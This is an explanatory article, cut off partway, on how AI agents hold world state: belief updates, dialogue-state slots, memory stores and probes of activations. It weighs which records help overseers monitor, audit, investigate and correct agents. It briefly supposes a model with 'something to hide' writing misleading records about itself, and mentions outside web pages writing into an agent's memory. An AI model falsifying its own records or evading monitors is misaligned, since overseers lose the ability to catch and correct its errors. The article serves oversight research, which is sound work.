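# Explicit and implicit world state in AI agents, and which of them oversight needs

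## World state, and what an overseer needs to know about it

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as repairing software or booking a trip. The language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. It can take in only a limited amount at once, and this limited space is called the context window. On each call, the surrounding software fills the window with instructions, the conversation so far, notes and the results of earlier steps. The model has only this text and what training left in its weights to work from. To do anything outside the conversation, it writes a request to a tool, such as a hotel search or a payment system. Ordinary software runs the request and puts the result into the context window, and the model produces its next step. This repeats until the task is over or somebody stops it.

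An agent has to keep track of facts such as what the user wants, whether a payment went through, and which hotels are full. The *world state* is the set of facts about a task and its surroundings that determine the right next action. An agent usually can't look these facts up in one place, so it estimates them from messages and tool results, some of which are late or wrong. This estimate is its *belief state*. Overseers have an interest in the estimate too, because an agent that is wrong about the world can take the wrong action even if it is otherwise competent. Whether they can see the estimate depends on where the agent keeps it.

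*Explicit state* is in a form that people or ordinary programs can read directly, such as fields, tables or sentences. *Implicit state* either exists only in a network's weights or activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), or is state that a reader has to work out afresh from a transcript. Anyone can read a transcript, but it is a log, a list of events in order, so the reader still has to work out the current state, as they would calculate a bank balance from a list of every deposit and withdrawal.

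### How a belief state changes

The theory of belief states is older than language models. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) divided an agent into a state estimator, which keeps the belief state up to date, and a policy, which chooses an action from the belief state alone. Their example was a robot in an office building that sometimes overshoots when it moves and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. It might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. If it kept only its best guess, it would lose the uncertainty about which floor it was on, and with it the reason to go and read a sign on the wall. They therefore defined a belief state as a probability distribution over all possible states, which is the strict sense of the term.

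After each action and observation, the estimator computes a new belief:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world before the action and s′ a possible state after it. The action is a, and o is the observation that followed. The old belief b(s) is the probability the agent gave to s, and b′(s′) is the probability it now gives to s′. P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a turns s into s′, and the sum Σₛ runs over every earlier state the world might have been in. P(o | s′) is the chance of observing o if s′ is true. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": once the right-hand side is worked out for every s′, dividing each result by their total makes the new probabilities add up to one. (In the full version the chance of an observation may depend on the action as well.)

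Kaelbling and colleagues give a small example with two states. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the reward door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. At the start, each side has probability 0.5. The agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the sum in the formula equals the old belief, and the products are 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 for left and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 for right. Dividing each by their total, 0.5, gives 0.85 and 0.15. Opening the right-hand door now would earn 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average, so listening again is better. If the agent hears the tiger on the left a second time, its belief that the tiger is there rises to about 0.97, and opening the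 right-hand door would earn about 6.7 points on average.

If an agent's belief state is properly computed, the agent can learn nothing more about the present from the details of its earlier actions and observations. An overseer may still want those details. In this example, the agent arrives at 0.97 after hearing left, left, and also after hearing left, right, left, left. Someone asking later why it opened the door would need the log to find out which sequence it heard.

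The agent can also do without explicit probabilities. The best policy for this problem is to listen until the tiger has been heard twice more on one side than on the other. Kaelbling and colleagues turned that policy into a graph in which each node specifies an action and each possible observation leads to another node. The agent tracks its current node, stores no probabilities, and acts just as well. Good performance is therefore not evidence that an agent contains a readable estimate of the world state. A person can still work out what each node represents in a small graph, but there is no similarly simple way to interpret the internal state of a large neural network.

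Language-model agents mostly do something looser than this arithmetic. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey, treats an agent's memory as its belief state, which is updated through summaries, searchable indexes or database entries instead of Bayesian calculation. Another survey, *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), formally defines an agent in a way that usefully separates the hidden states of the environment from the states of the agent's memory, with a different rule for updating each. Nothing in the definition makes the memory agree with the environment.

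### One fact in five places

Suppose a user asks a software travel agent for a hotel in the city centre. The agent runs a search, and then the user asks for the north of the city instead. One fact about the world, the area the user wants, has changed, and different agent designs store that fact in very different places.

| Where the fact sits | What is there after the change |
|---|---|
| Slot: a named field in a dialogue system's state | Hotel area: north. The old value is gone. |
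| Reasoning text: what the model writes before it acts | A sentence such as "They want the north now, so the first search no longer applies." |
| External memory: a store the agent writes to and reads from across steps or sessions | Possibly two notes, one about a central hotel and one about the north |
| State register for the task: a structured record outside the model, with stated rules for updating it | Area: north, from the second message. Search: to be repeated. Booking: not started. |
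| Activations | A pattern of numbers that differs from the pattern for "centre", with no label on it |

The transcript also contains the fact, but as two requests, and a reader has to know that the later one overrides the earlier. This is easy with two messages, but it would be harder with two hundred, or if the user had written something vaguer, such as "perhaps somewhere quieter would be nice, maybe north."

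Each place where an agent keeps world state has a different problem. A slot holds one value and doesn't record how uncertain that value is. A memory store may keep both an old note and a newer one and return the old one, and Du remarks that stale recall can be worse than no recall. Activations can't be read directly, so researchers have to train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from them.

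### What the overseer has to do

An overseer, whether a person or another program, has four different jobs, and the hotel comes up differently in each.

One job is to notice an error before the agent acts on it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, calls the relevant property monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well one can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. A second language model now commonly does this job, reviewing the agent's tool calls, its reasoning text or both in order to block bad actions before they do harm (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). But a request to book a room in the centre is an ordinary action, and it is a mistake only because of what the user now wants. A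 monitor that sees only the request therefore cannot detect the mistake.

An auditor assesses the whole system rather than a single booking. The audit checks whether the agent keeps up when people change their minds, across thousands of conversations, including kinds that the testers did not think of. The auditor wants records that have the same form in every case, and wants to be able to alter a record and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

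An investigator looks for the cause after the user has turned up at a hotel on the wrong side of town. The agent may have misread the second message, written down the wrong area, or written down the right one and never looked at it. The investigator can't tell which happened from a record of the final state alone. They need to know what the record held at each step and which message each entry came from, its *provenance*. If there is a dispute over whether the agent cancelled the first booking, they also need a *receipt*, meaning verifiable evidence of the cancellation and not just the agent's statement.

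The overseer also has to correct the error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as monitoring plus intervening, and observes that an intervention may have to reach several layers of a system, from a human check on the output to changes in the data pipeline or full retraining. Changing one field from "centre" to "north" is about the easiest intervention, but it repairs only one booking. If the agent tends to ignore changes of mind, the fault lies in the model or the software around it, and editing fields won't fix it.

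### Five tests for a record

Whether a given record is any use for these jobs comes down to five questions.

1. Is it accurate? The area field should hold "north" if the user wants the north.
2. Is it complete? A correct area is little help if the record omits that the user needs step-free access.
3. Can people or ordinary programs read it?
4. Does it drive the action? This is *causal use*: if someone changes the record, the agent's action changes accordingly.
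5. Who can write to it? The candidates include the user, the model, the surrounding software, and perhaps the author of a web page that the agent happens to open.

A record can pass some of these tests and fail others because they concern different relationships. Accuracy and completeness depend on how well the record matches the world, readability depends on whether its reader can understand it, and causal use depends on whether the agent uses it to choose its next step.

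A slot can be readable and correctly hold "north", yet the agent may still book somewhere in the centre if it builds its search request from the transcript and never consults the slot. Activations do drive the action, since the network computes its output from them, but nobody can read them unaided.

Summaries tend to fail by leaving things out. Many agents condense older history to make room in the context window. Du gives a constructed example of an assistant that has 50 user interactions a day and has condensed the history of its first week at least three times. An instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly is the sort of rare detail that tends to vanish by the third round. The agent then acts on a summary that may be accurate but no longer includes the instruction. Du says the example mirrors problems reported in deployed chatbots and coding assistants.

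It is easy to overlook who controls what gets written to memory. In some systems fixed rules decide, for instance by adding a summary every so many turns. In others the model decides by calling memory tools, or developers train it to manage its memory. Du considers fixed rules predictable and easy to debug, but notes that they don't adapt to context. Under any of these arrangements, one bad write can pollute the memory for many steps. A record that the model writes about itself may work quite well for catching honest mistakes but be much less useful against a model that has something to hide. A log that the surrounding software writes is harder for the model to falsify, but someone has to work out the state from it.

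The jobs also depend on the tests to different degrees. Suppose a separate program tracks the user's wishes and the agent never looks at its record. The record has no causal use, but an overseer can still use it to flag a central booking before the payment goes out. The overseer can't use it to correct the agent, because editing it doesn't change what the agent does. An investigator could learn from it what the agent should have relied on, but not what it did rely on.

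The usual evidence for keeping records doesn't establish any of this, because it concerns how well the agent performs. Du cites a benchmark of interdependent tasks spread over several sessions, on which agents with an active memory completed over 80% of tasks and agents that relied on a long context window alone completed roughly 45%. That is a large gain in reliability, but completion rates don't measure whether a person reading the memory would have spotted the failing runs.

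### Will memory stay in text?

Agents currently store memories and exchange messages mostly in text, which an overseer can read. *Loss of Oversight*, published by AISI in May 2026, examines how this and other aids to oversight might decay. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from leading AI developers, government, non-governmental organisations and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. They counted memory architectures among five sources of evidence about a system, alongside its behaviour, its reasoning text, its internal activations and training for honesty.

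As Taylor summarises it, the worry about memory is that future systems might store memories as vectors, lists of numbers that a network can use but a person cannot read, or might keep updating their weights between sessions. The second possibility is more drastic. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* distinguishes a chatbot that looks up a user's name in a stored note, without changing its weights, from a system that learns continually, whose weights in its sixth month differ from the ones its developers evaluated. If the preference for the north went into the weights, there would be no entry for anyone to read, date or delete.

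The study bases its view of how likely this is on expert judgement, not measurement, and the experts disagreed. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a companion post, lists among their disputes whether designs that reason entirely in internal states will replace reasoning in text. It also acknowledges that existing techniques largely work on today's systems. The study recommends keeping reasoning and memory in text where possible, and keeping logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. That seems sensible, but text by itself satisfies only the readability test, because a note in plain English can still be false. Since May the institute has also measured monitorability in its pre-release tests of leading models. In December 2026 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening,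 some faster than the institute had anticipated.

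## The belief state in dialogue systems

Companies used software to handle phone bookings and enquiries long before language models could hold a conversation. These programs, which researchers call *task-oriented dialogue systems*, keep an explicit record of what the user wants. Researchers have scored the accuracy of that record on shared test data since 2013.

The record is a set of slots. Before the system goes into service, its designers write a *schema*, or ontology, which lists the domains it covers (hotels, trains and so on), the slots in each domain and often the values each slot can take. The *dialogue state* is the set of slots filled so far. Lee, Cheng and Ostendorf (2023), in *OrchestraLLM*, define it formally as a set of triples of domain, slot and value, such as (hotel, area, north). The traveller who wanted a hotel might fill the slots like this:

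| What the user has just done | Hotel slots afterwards |
|---|---|
| Asked for a hotel in the city centre | area: centre |
| Asked for the north instead | area: north |
| Added that it must be cheap and have parking | area: north; price: cheap; parking: yes |
| Chosen the Mill House from the results, for two nights from Friday | area: north; price: cheap; parking: yes; name: Mill House; day: Friday; nights: 2 |

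### From the user's words to the reply

A classical system passes each turn through a chain of separate modules. When the traveller asks for the north, they do the following:

1. The language-understanding module converts the sentence into a *dialogue act*, a short formal description of what it means: inform(area = north).
2. The state tracker applies the act to the old state, replacing "centre" with "north".
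3. The system queries its hotel database with the filled slots and gets back, say, nine hotels.
4. The policy chooses the system's own dialogue act. Nine hotels are too many to read out, so it chooses request(price).
5. The language generator turns that act into a sentence, such as "There are nine hotels in the north. What is your price range?"

In *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, a review of the field, Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) explain that the policy was usually a flow chart. A spoken system first has to run a speech recogniser, and at the time of the review, recognisers got 15% to 30% of words wrong in places such as cars and public spaces. A flow chart that treats misrecognised words as fact will fill a slot with the wrong value and carry on, so designers had to add error checks and recovery routines by hand. These systems were expensive to build and often fragile.

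### Keeping several guesses

The remedy was to record the uncertainty as well. A recogniser can output a list of its best guesses with a probability for each, and a tracker can combine these lists over several turns. Suppose that for the user's first utterance the guesses are hotel (0.5), restaurant (0.3) and bar (0.2). The system asks again, and this time they are bar (0.5), restaurant (0.4) and hotel (0.1). A system that keeps only the top guess would record a hotel and then a bar. If all three were equally likely to begin with, multiplying the two lists gives 0.05 for hotel, 0.12 for restaurant and 0.10 for bar. Dividing by the total gives 19%, 44% and 37%, so restaurant is now the most likely, although it was second in both lists.

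This is the belief update from the tiger problem, with the user's goal in place of the tiger's location. The "POMDP" in the review's title stands for partially observable Markov decision process, the formal name for such problems. The tiger problem has only two states, but even a moderately sized dialogue system can easily have more than 10¹⁰, which is too many to update one by one.

*The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management* (Young, Schatzmann and colleagues, 2007) groups user goals that the conversation has not yet told apart, so the system never has to list goals that nobody has mentioned. At the start, every possible goal sits in one group with probability 1. When the user mentions a bar, the system splits the group. Goals that involve a bar get 0.4, a share the designers set in advance, and all other goals keep the remaining 0.6. A mention of Chinese food would split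 a group again.

A split only divides probability that is already there. The evidence comes in through the update:

b′(p′, u′, h′) ∝ P(o′ | u′) × P(u′ | p′, a) × Σₕ [ P(h′ | p′, u′, h, a) × P(p′ | p) × b(p, h) ]

Here p′ is a group of goals that has split off from an earlier group p, u′ is what the user actually said, and o′ is the recogniser's output. The system's last act is a, and h and h′ are the dialogue history before and after the turn. P(o′ | u′) is the recogniser's probability for that utterance. P(u′ | p′, a) is the probability that a user with a goal in p′ would say u′ in response to a, and it is zero if the utterance doesn't fit the goal. The history term is 1 if the new history is consistent with events and 0 if it isn't. P(p′ | p) is the share of p's belief that p′ receives in the split, and b(p, h) is the belief before the turn.

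Young, Schatzmann and colleagues built a tourist information system on this model and published a sample conversation. The user asks for a restaurant, but the system wrongly ranks a hotel as more likely and asks whether the user wants one. The user repeats the request. By about the fourth turn the two possibilities have similar probabilities, so the system asks the user to choose. Meanwhile, evidence that the user wants Russian food builds up, and after two more confirmations the system recommends a suitable restaurant, although nobody had programmed a routine for recovering from this mistake.

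Most of the evidence for the system came from simulated users, which also supplied the roughly 100,000 practice dialogues it needed to learn a policy. To keep learning manageable, the designers gave the policy only a summary of the belief state, containing the one or two most probable goals and a simplified history. Editing the probability of the tenth most likely goal would therefore have changed the belief state without changing the system's next action.

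Other designs kept a separate probability table for each slot, such as one for area and one for food. Separate tables are easier to read but can lose connections between slots. The review gives the example of a city where most restaurants are in the centre, a fact that separate tables for food and area would not capture.

### Neural trackers, and state written as text

In the Dialog State Tracking Challenge of 2013, research groups compared their trackers on the same recorded conversations. Neural networks did well in it and in its successors, and hand-written rules and older statistical models fell out of use. The next common test was MultiWOZ, a 2018 dataset of 10,438 written conversations between people, with one playing the system. The conversations cover hotels, trains, restaurants and four other domains, often moving from one to another, and have nearly 14 turns on average.

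Many early neural trackers chose each slot's value from a list in the schema. That becomes slow and inflexible as the lists grow, and people don't always use the schema's words. Song and Hu (2020), in *Point-Or-Generate Dialogue State Tracker*, therefore trained one component to find values in the user's own words and another to infer values the user had only implied. They found that even among the values users stated, about a third differed slightly from the schema's wording, such as "moderately" for "moderate".

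Other values depend on several turns. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Explanation for Dialogue State Tracking*, estimate that this is true of nearly 40% of examples in popular datasets. In one example, the user settles on the discounted hotel. An earlier turn identifies it as the York Hotel, and a still earlier one gives its rating, so the tracker should record five stars although the user never asked for them. Xu and colleagues trained a tracker to explain each value using the turns it came from, which raised accuracy by about one percentage point over a comparable tracker. The explanation resembles a record of the value's provenance, but an auditor couldn't assume that it shows how the network arrived at the value, because the tracker writes the value first and can leave out the explanation to save time.

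Once language models could produce structured text, a single model could do the work of several modules. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. The model reads the conversation H and writes the state S as a line of text, for example "Restaurant {food = Italian, area = center}". Ordinary software uses that line to fetch data D from the database. The model then writes an action A, followed by the reply R. In terms of probabilities, the model's work splits into three factors:

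P(S | H) × P(A | H, S, D) × P(R | H, S, D, A)

The conversation H appears in all three. The state determines what the database returns, but the model can also use the user's original words when it chooses its action and reply. If the line reads "north" and the conversation contains both "north" and "centre", the design doesn't guarantee that the reply will follow the line.

A line like this also doesn't record uncertainty. Lee and colleagues' small tracker, for instance, always writes the most probable next piece of text, so a value that was only slightly more probable than the alternative looks the same in the record as one that was nearly certain. In the close case, the older systems would have had a reason to check with the user.

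### What end-to-end training did to the record

Developers used to train each module separately, which made it hard to move a system to a new domain. In *end-to-end* training, they adjust the whole system together, from the user's words to the final reply. This makes the explicit state optional, because the network can pass information from one step to the next as numbers.

In *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network Model with Belief Tracking*, Liu and Lane (2017) kept an explicit belief state. Their network summarised the conversation in a list of numbers, its hidden state, and used that list to compute a probability for every value of every slot. The most likely values went into a template for the restaurant search. They contrast this with Bordes and Weston's earlier memory network, which picked its reply from a list of candidates without tracking state. Liu and Lane's network chose the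 reference reply 52.8% of the time, against 41.1% for the memory network. The comparison somewhat favours Liu and Lane's network because it also trained on labelled slot values, although the memory network had some additional features of its own.

The slots in this network controlled only part of its behavior. Changing the area slot would change the restaurant search and any mention of the area in the reply, but the network chose the form of its reply from the hidden state, which it also carried into the next turn. When Liu and Lane fed the slot values back into the network, so that the next turn would start from the explicit record as well as the hidden state, accuracy fell slightly. This surprised them, and they attributed it to a shortage of training data.

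### How small errors add up

Trackers are usually scored by *joint goal accuracy*, which *ESAinsTOD* (2026) defines as the share of user turns at which all the predicted slot values exactly match the correct ones. A turn with nine correct slots and one wrong slot therefore counts as incorrect.

Joint accuracy counts a turn as correct only if every slot is right, so good trackers score lower than most people would expect. If a tracker gets each slot right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n slots right with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.97, it gets all five slots right 86% of the time and all ten right 74% of the time. Real errors aren't quite independent. Liu and Lane's tracker got the area right on 90% of turns, the food on 84% and the price on 93%. Independent errors would give a joint accuracy of 70%, but the measured figure was 73%, so errors in different slots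 tended to fall on the same turns.

Song and Hu's tracker scored 88.7% on a restaurant dataset with three slots and 39.2% on MultiWOZ, which has 35 slots in the version they used. MultiWOZ also has about 45 times as many possible values and mixes several domains.

Errors also add up over turns. Many trackers predict only what changed in the latest turn and apply the change to the old state, so a mistake stays in the state until a later change overwrites it. Lee and colleagues found that a tracker based on ChatGPT got the latest changes right on 78% of turns, but the accumulated state right on only 50%.

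Joint goal accuracy is a rather blunt measure for an overseer because it counts a missed request for parking the same as a hotel in the wrong part of town. It also depends on human labels, many of which were wrong. According to *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026), version 2.1 of MultiWOZ corrected more than 32% of the state labels, across over 40% of turns, and version 2.2 corrected still more. Scores on different versions are therefore not directly comparable, and some answers marked wrong on the earliest version were probably correct.

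### What developers gained, and what they paid

Suppose the traveller asks for hotels in the north but gets a list of central ones. A developer can open the log for that turn and compare what each module produced. If the dialogue act is inform(area = centre), the understanding module made the error. If the act has "north" but the state has "centre", the fault is in the tracker. If the state is right but the search is wrong, the fault is in the code that builds the query. Liu and Lane call this tracing tedious, because an early error can pass through every later module before anybody notices it. It isn't possible in the memory network, which has no state to compare with the reply.

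The user can check the record as well. The system can ask, "You want a restaurant serving Russian food?" Only the user knows whether that slot value is right, and a "no" identifies the value to change. Developers could also test each module alone. They could score a tracker against labelled conversations without running a policy or a database, or give the policy a perfect state and see how it performed.

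The schema was the biggest drawback. If the designers didn't include a slot for step-free access, the tracker can't record that request, and an overseer who reads only the slots can't tell that it's missing. Adding a slot later could take a lot of work, because some trackers used a separate model for each slot and needed a new one. Later trackers take a description of the schema as input so that developers can change it without starting again, but this only partly works. In the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset's test conversations, 77% of turns involve at least one domain missing from the training data. Lee and colleagues' ChatGPT-based tracker had a joint goal accuracy of 33% on that test.

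Specialised trackers also need labelled examples, and the training set of MultiWOZ alone has more than 113,000 turns. Tracker errors also affect the later modules. If the tracker wrongly fills the area slot with "centre", the database returns central hotels, the policy picks one, and the language generator describes it fluently. The user gets the wrong hotel even though every module after the tracker worked correctly.

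### General language models as trackers

When ChatGPT appeared, it seemed possible that a general language model could do all of this without special training. Hudeček and Dušek (2023), in *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, tested ChatGPT and four openly available models. They called each model three times per turn, once to identify the domain, once to list the slots that had changed, and once to write the reply. In early trials, the models struggled to repeat the full state consistently at every turn, so ordinary software kept the record and applied the changes. The software also queried the database and put the results into the prompt for the reply.

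On MultiWOZ 2.2, ChatGPT reached a joint goal accuracy of 13% from instructions alone, and 27% when the prompt also included a few similar examples. The other four models did worse, scoring between 2% and 16%. The best specialised trackers reached 60%.

Hudeček and Dušek then replaced the model's state with the correct one. With examples in the prompt, the share of conversations in which ChatGPT met the user's goal rose from 44% to 68%. The best specialised system reached 82%. Poor tracking therefore caused a good part of the failures, though about a third of conversations still failed with the correct state. Correcting the state changed what the system did, which is evidence that the system used it. This doesn't show that the model itself relied on the state, because a correct state also produces correct database results, and those may have been enough to cause the improvement.

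People had more success with ChatGPT than these scores suggest. In a small in-house trial, six annotators held 25 conversations with it and judged 76% of them successful. They reported that it had captured everything they said in 88% of the conversations, with about one clarification or correction per conversation. The trial shows how much a strict automatic score leaves out when users can correct mistakes during the conversation.

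Some of the failures matter for oversight. One of the open models, Tk-Instruct, copied the belief state from the example in its prompt in roughly 10% of the failed conversations that Hudeček and Dušek inspected. The copied state was readable and well formed but recorded a different user's requests, so a check on the format alone would have passed it. Hudeček and Dušek suggested pairing a general model with a specialised tracker.

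Results published in 2026 still favour that division of labour, but they come from older models. Zhu, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024.

| System | Joint goal accuracy on MultiWOZ 2.2 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, instructions only | 32.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with examples | 38.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with examples and written reasoning | 37.1% |
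| TOATOD, a specialised tracker from 2023 | 63.8% |
| GEM, small trained models combined with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.2% |

In GEM, small trained models decide which slots to fill, and the language model fills in the values. The same Claude model went from 38% to 65% when it was given a list of slots to fill. It seems to have been fairly good at finding values and much worse at judging which slots the annotators would have counted as filled. Part of that difference may come from the dataset's labelling conventions, which Lee and colleagues point out that small models learn during training, while a general model has to guess them from a few examples. Both language models that Zhu and colleagues tested are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the 38% result doesn't show how well the newer models would do.

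Keeping the record this way also takes time. The small models in GEM pick out the slots in 5 to 21 milliseconds per turn. Filling in the values then takes about two seconds with Llama and four with Claude, before the system starts composing a reply.

Some new research systems still write out their slots. ESAinsTOD, from March 2026, trains one model end to end on many schemas and has it track slot values as one of its tasks. A general-purpose model can also skip this step and write the hotel search directly from the conversation. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) compares explicit trackers with a controller that instead reads such a model's activations.

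## State held in a language model's activations

A general-purpose language model that writes a hotel search directly from the conversation fills in no slots, so nobody can look up which area it will search before it searches. Its activations may hold an equivalent of the slots, or the model may work without one. Researchers were arguing long before language models about the broader question of whether a competent agent needs any internal model of the world.

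### Competence and world models

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in "Intelligence without representation" that an agent could produce every kind of intelligent behaviour by continually sensing its surroundings and reacting to them, without first learning an explicit representation of them. He proposed that the world is its own best model. A robot that can sense a wall, for example, doesn't need a map to avoid it.

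*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) grants that the history of AI has largely favoured Brooks. Developers have trained agents that do well on a wide range of tasks without any explicit model. But the paper proves that an agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model anyway. A world model here means an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a turns state s into s′. The belief update in the tiger problem uses the same quantity to predict an action's effect.

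The proof needs these conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent sees the full state at every step. Given the same history and the same goal, it always takes the same action.
- The goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
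- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. A perfect agent has δ = 0.

Someone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then recover each probability P with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 50, and an action that works half the time, the error is at most about 0.11. If the agent could handle goals of depth 5,000, the error would be at most about 0.01. The bound is less informative for rare outcomes. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, the bound at depth 50 is about 0.007, seven times the probability, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about that outcome and still meet the conditions.

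The proof works by making the agent choose between two bets. Suppose a hotel's booking site accepts requests with some unknown probability. A questioner gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button and then have at most k of its next 20 requests accepted, or press a blue button and then have more than k accepted. A competent agent presses the button for the likelier outcome. The questioner repeats this with different values of k. If the agent presses blue up to k = 13 and red from k = 14, the site probably accepts about 14 requests in 20, or 70%.

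The theorem doesn't cover every competent agent. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only ever pursues the immediate result of its next action needs no world model, by constructing one that is optimal whatever the probabilities are. Some of the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered an accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average at long ones. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents that choose partly at random. Randomness weakens the guarantee but doesn't remove it. With δ = 0.1, goals of depth 101 and an action that works half the time, the largest possible error rises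 from about 0.07 to about 0.12.

### Why an extractable model isn't a readable one

Richens and colleagues think this is good for safety, because an overseer could in principle extract an accurate model from any sufficiently capable agent, even without access to its activations. The extracted model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable.

In practice, the questioning would take far too long. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has up to 2,000 transition probabilities, and each needs its own series of bets. A dialogue system has vastly more states, and the questioner has to define them all before starting. Richens and colleagues leave the development of scalable methods to future work.

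The method also recovers how the world works, not the agent's possibly mistaken picture of it. The guarantee depends on the agent being competent, so it is weakest where the agent is wrong, which is where an overseer needs help. One can recover the agent's picture by assuming instead that the agent acts almost optimally according to it, but this presupposes that the picture exists.

The overseer of a travel agent most wants to know where the agent is about to look for a hotel, and even a perfect world model would leave that out. The model covers standing facts about the world, such as how booking sites respond to requests. Whether this user now wants the north is a fact about the current state, which the original theorem assumes the agent can see. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper, makes the same distinction between a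 model that predicts and a representation of the state alone. The proof shows that the information is somewhere in the agent's pattern of choices, but not that the agent uses its model to plan.

### Training a probe

To find out what a network's activations contain about the current state, researchers usually train a probe. For the hotel example, they would go through these steps:

1. Collect conversations in which people have labelled the state at every turn, including whether the user has asked for a particular area.
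2. Run the language model on these conversations without changing it, and save its activations at a chosen layer and a chosen position, such as the last position before it writes a search. Each saved activation is a list of numbers, x.
3. Find a list of weights w and a constant b that make the score w·x + b high when the area slot is active and low when it isn't. Another small function turns the score into a probability.
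4. Freeze the probe and test it on conversations it wasn't trained on.

A high accuracy can still mean very little. If the area slot is active on 80% of turns, a probe that always answers "active" is right 80% of the time. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, corrects for this with a measure called recovery:

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

Here "majority" is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. On the area slot, where majority is 80%, a probe with 90% accuracy would have a recovery of 0.5, since 90% is halfway from 80% to 100%.

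Allchin tested whether an agent that learns to earn reward also learns to track the state of its task. The tasks were small hidden machines whose state the experimenter always knew. In one, each step produces a 0 or a 1, and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent picks the symbol on about half of the steps, and the rest are random. It sees every symbol but never the state, and it earns a reward only if the final number of 1s is even. An agent that has kept track can guarantee success when it picks the last symbol and has a 50% chance otherwise, so the best possible success rate is 75%. Random play succeeds 50% of the time, which is two-thirds of the best possible rate.

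With a weak training method, the agent scored no better than random play and the probe detected no trace of the state, even when Allchin trained the agent for five times as long. The network was able to hold the state, because the same kind of network learned to output it perfectly when trained on the correct answers. With a stronger training method, the agent reached about 80% of the best possible score, and the probe detected part of the state.

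The structure of the task made a large difference. In the even-or-odd task, no symbol leads from two different states to the same one, so an agent that has lost count stays wrong until it makes another mistake. Allchin tested 103 new machines with this property, and on 86 of them the agent failed to learn the state well enough for the probe to recover it. Mistakes about which hotel area a user wants are easier to recover from, because "north" leads to the same state whatever the user wanted before. Tracking whether a setting is on after a long series of toggles is closer to the even-or-odd task.

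Most of the agents in which the probe did not find the state also earned little reward, and agents rarely earned high reward without the state. Reward was therefore a decent guide to whether an agent held the state in these experiments, but not proof. A probe can also find the state in an agent that plays badly. The networks had only about 63,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than a language model has.

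### Decoding and use

A probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the rest of the network uses it. Similarly, a hotel's guest book might let anyone look up each guest's home town, even if the towns had no effect on who got which room. The probe may also compute some of the information itself. Richens and colleagues point out that when researchers train a probe on labelled examples, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe, or the two together.

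A better test is to change the activations and see how the agent's action changes. Allchin shifts them in the direction that the probe reads, checks whether the next action changes as expected from the rules of the task, and compares the result with an equally large shift in a random direction. Some networks pass such tests. In earlier work that Allchin describes, researchers trained a network only to predict moves in the board game Othello. They could read the board position from its activations with a simple probe, and they showed that the network's predictions depended on this encoded position.

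A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing. The network may hold it in a form the probe can't read, or produce it a moment later.

### Where the hotel area is readable

Both problems appear in a September 2026 study by Dokme and Heck. They looked for conversational state inside eight language models from four families, using conversations from MultiWOZ and the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset. The models wrote their database searches directly from the conversation. The researchers probed each model at the point where the user stated a value and at the last position before the model wrote its search.

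| What the probe looked for in MultiWOZ | Where it looked | Score across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Which domain is active, such as hotels | Just before the search | F1 .926 to .976 |
| Which slots the user has constrained | Just before the search | F1 .752 to .808 |
| What information the user has asked for | Just before the search | F1 .662 to .802 |
| The exact value, such as "north" | Where the user stated it | Accuracy .961 to .993 |
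| The exact value, such as "north" | Just before the search | Accuracy .182 to .313 |

F1 combines the share of the probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The two rows on exact values cover the same 3,255 cases. In each case, the search came three turns after the user stated the value.

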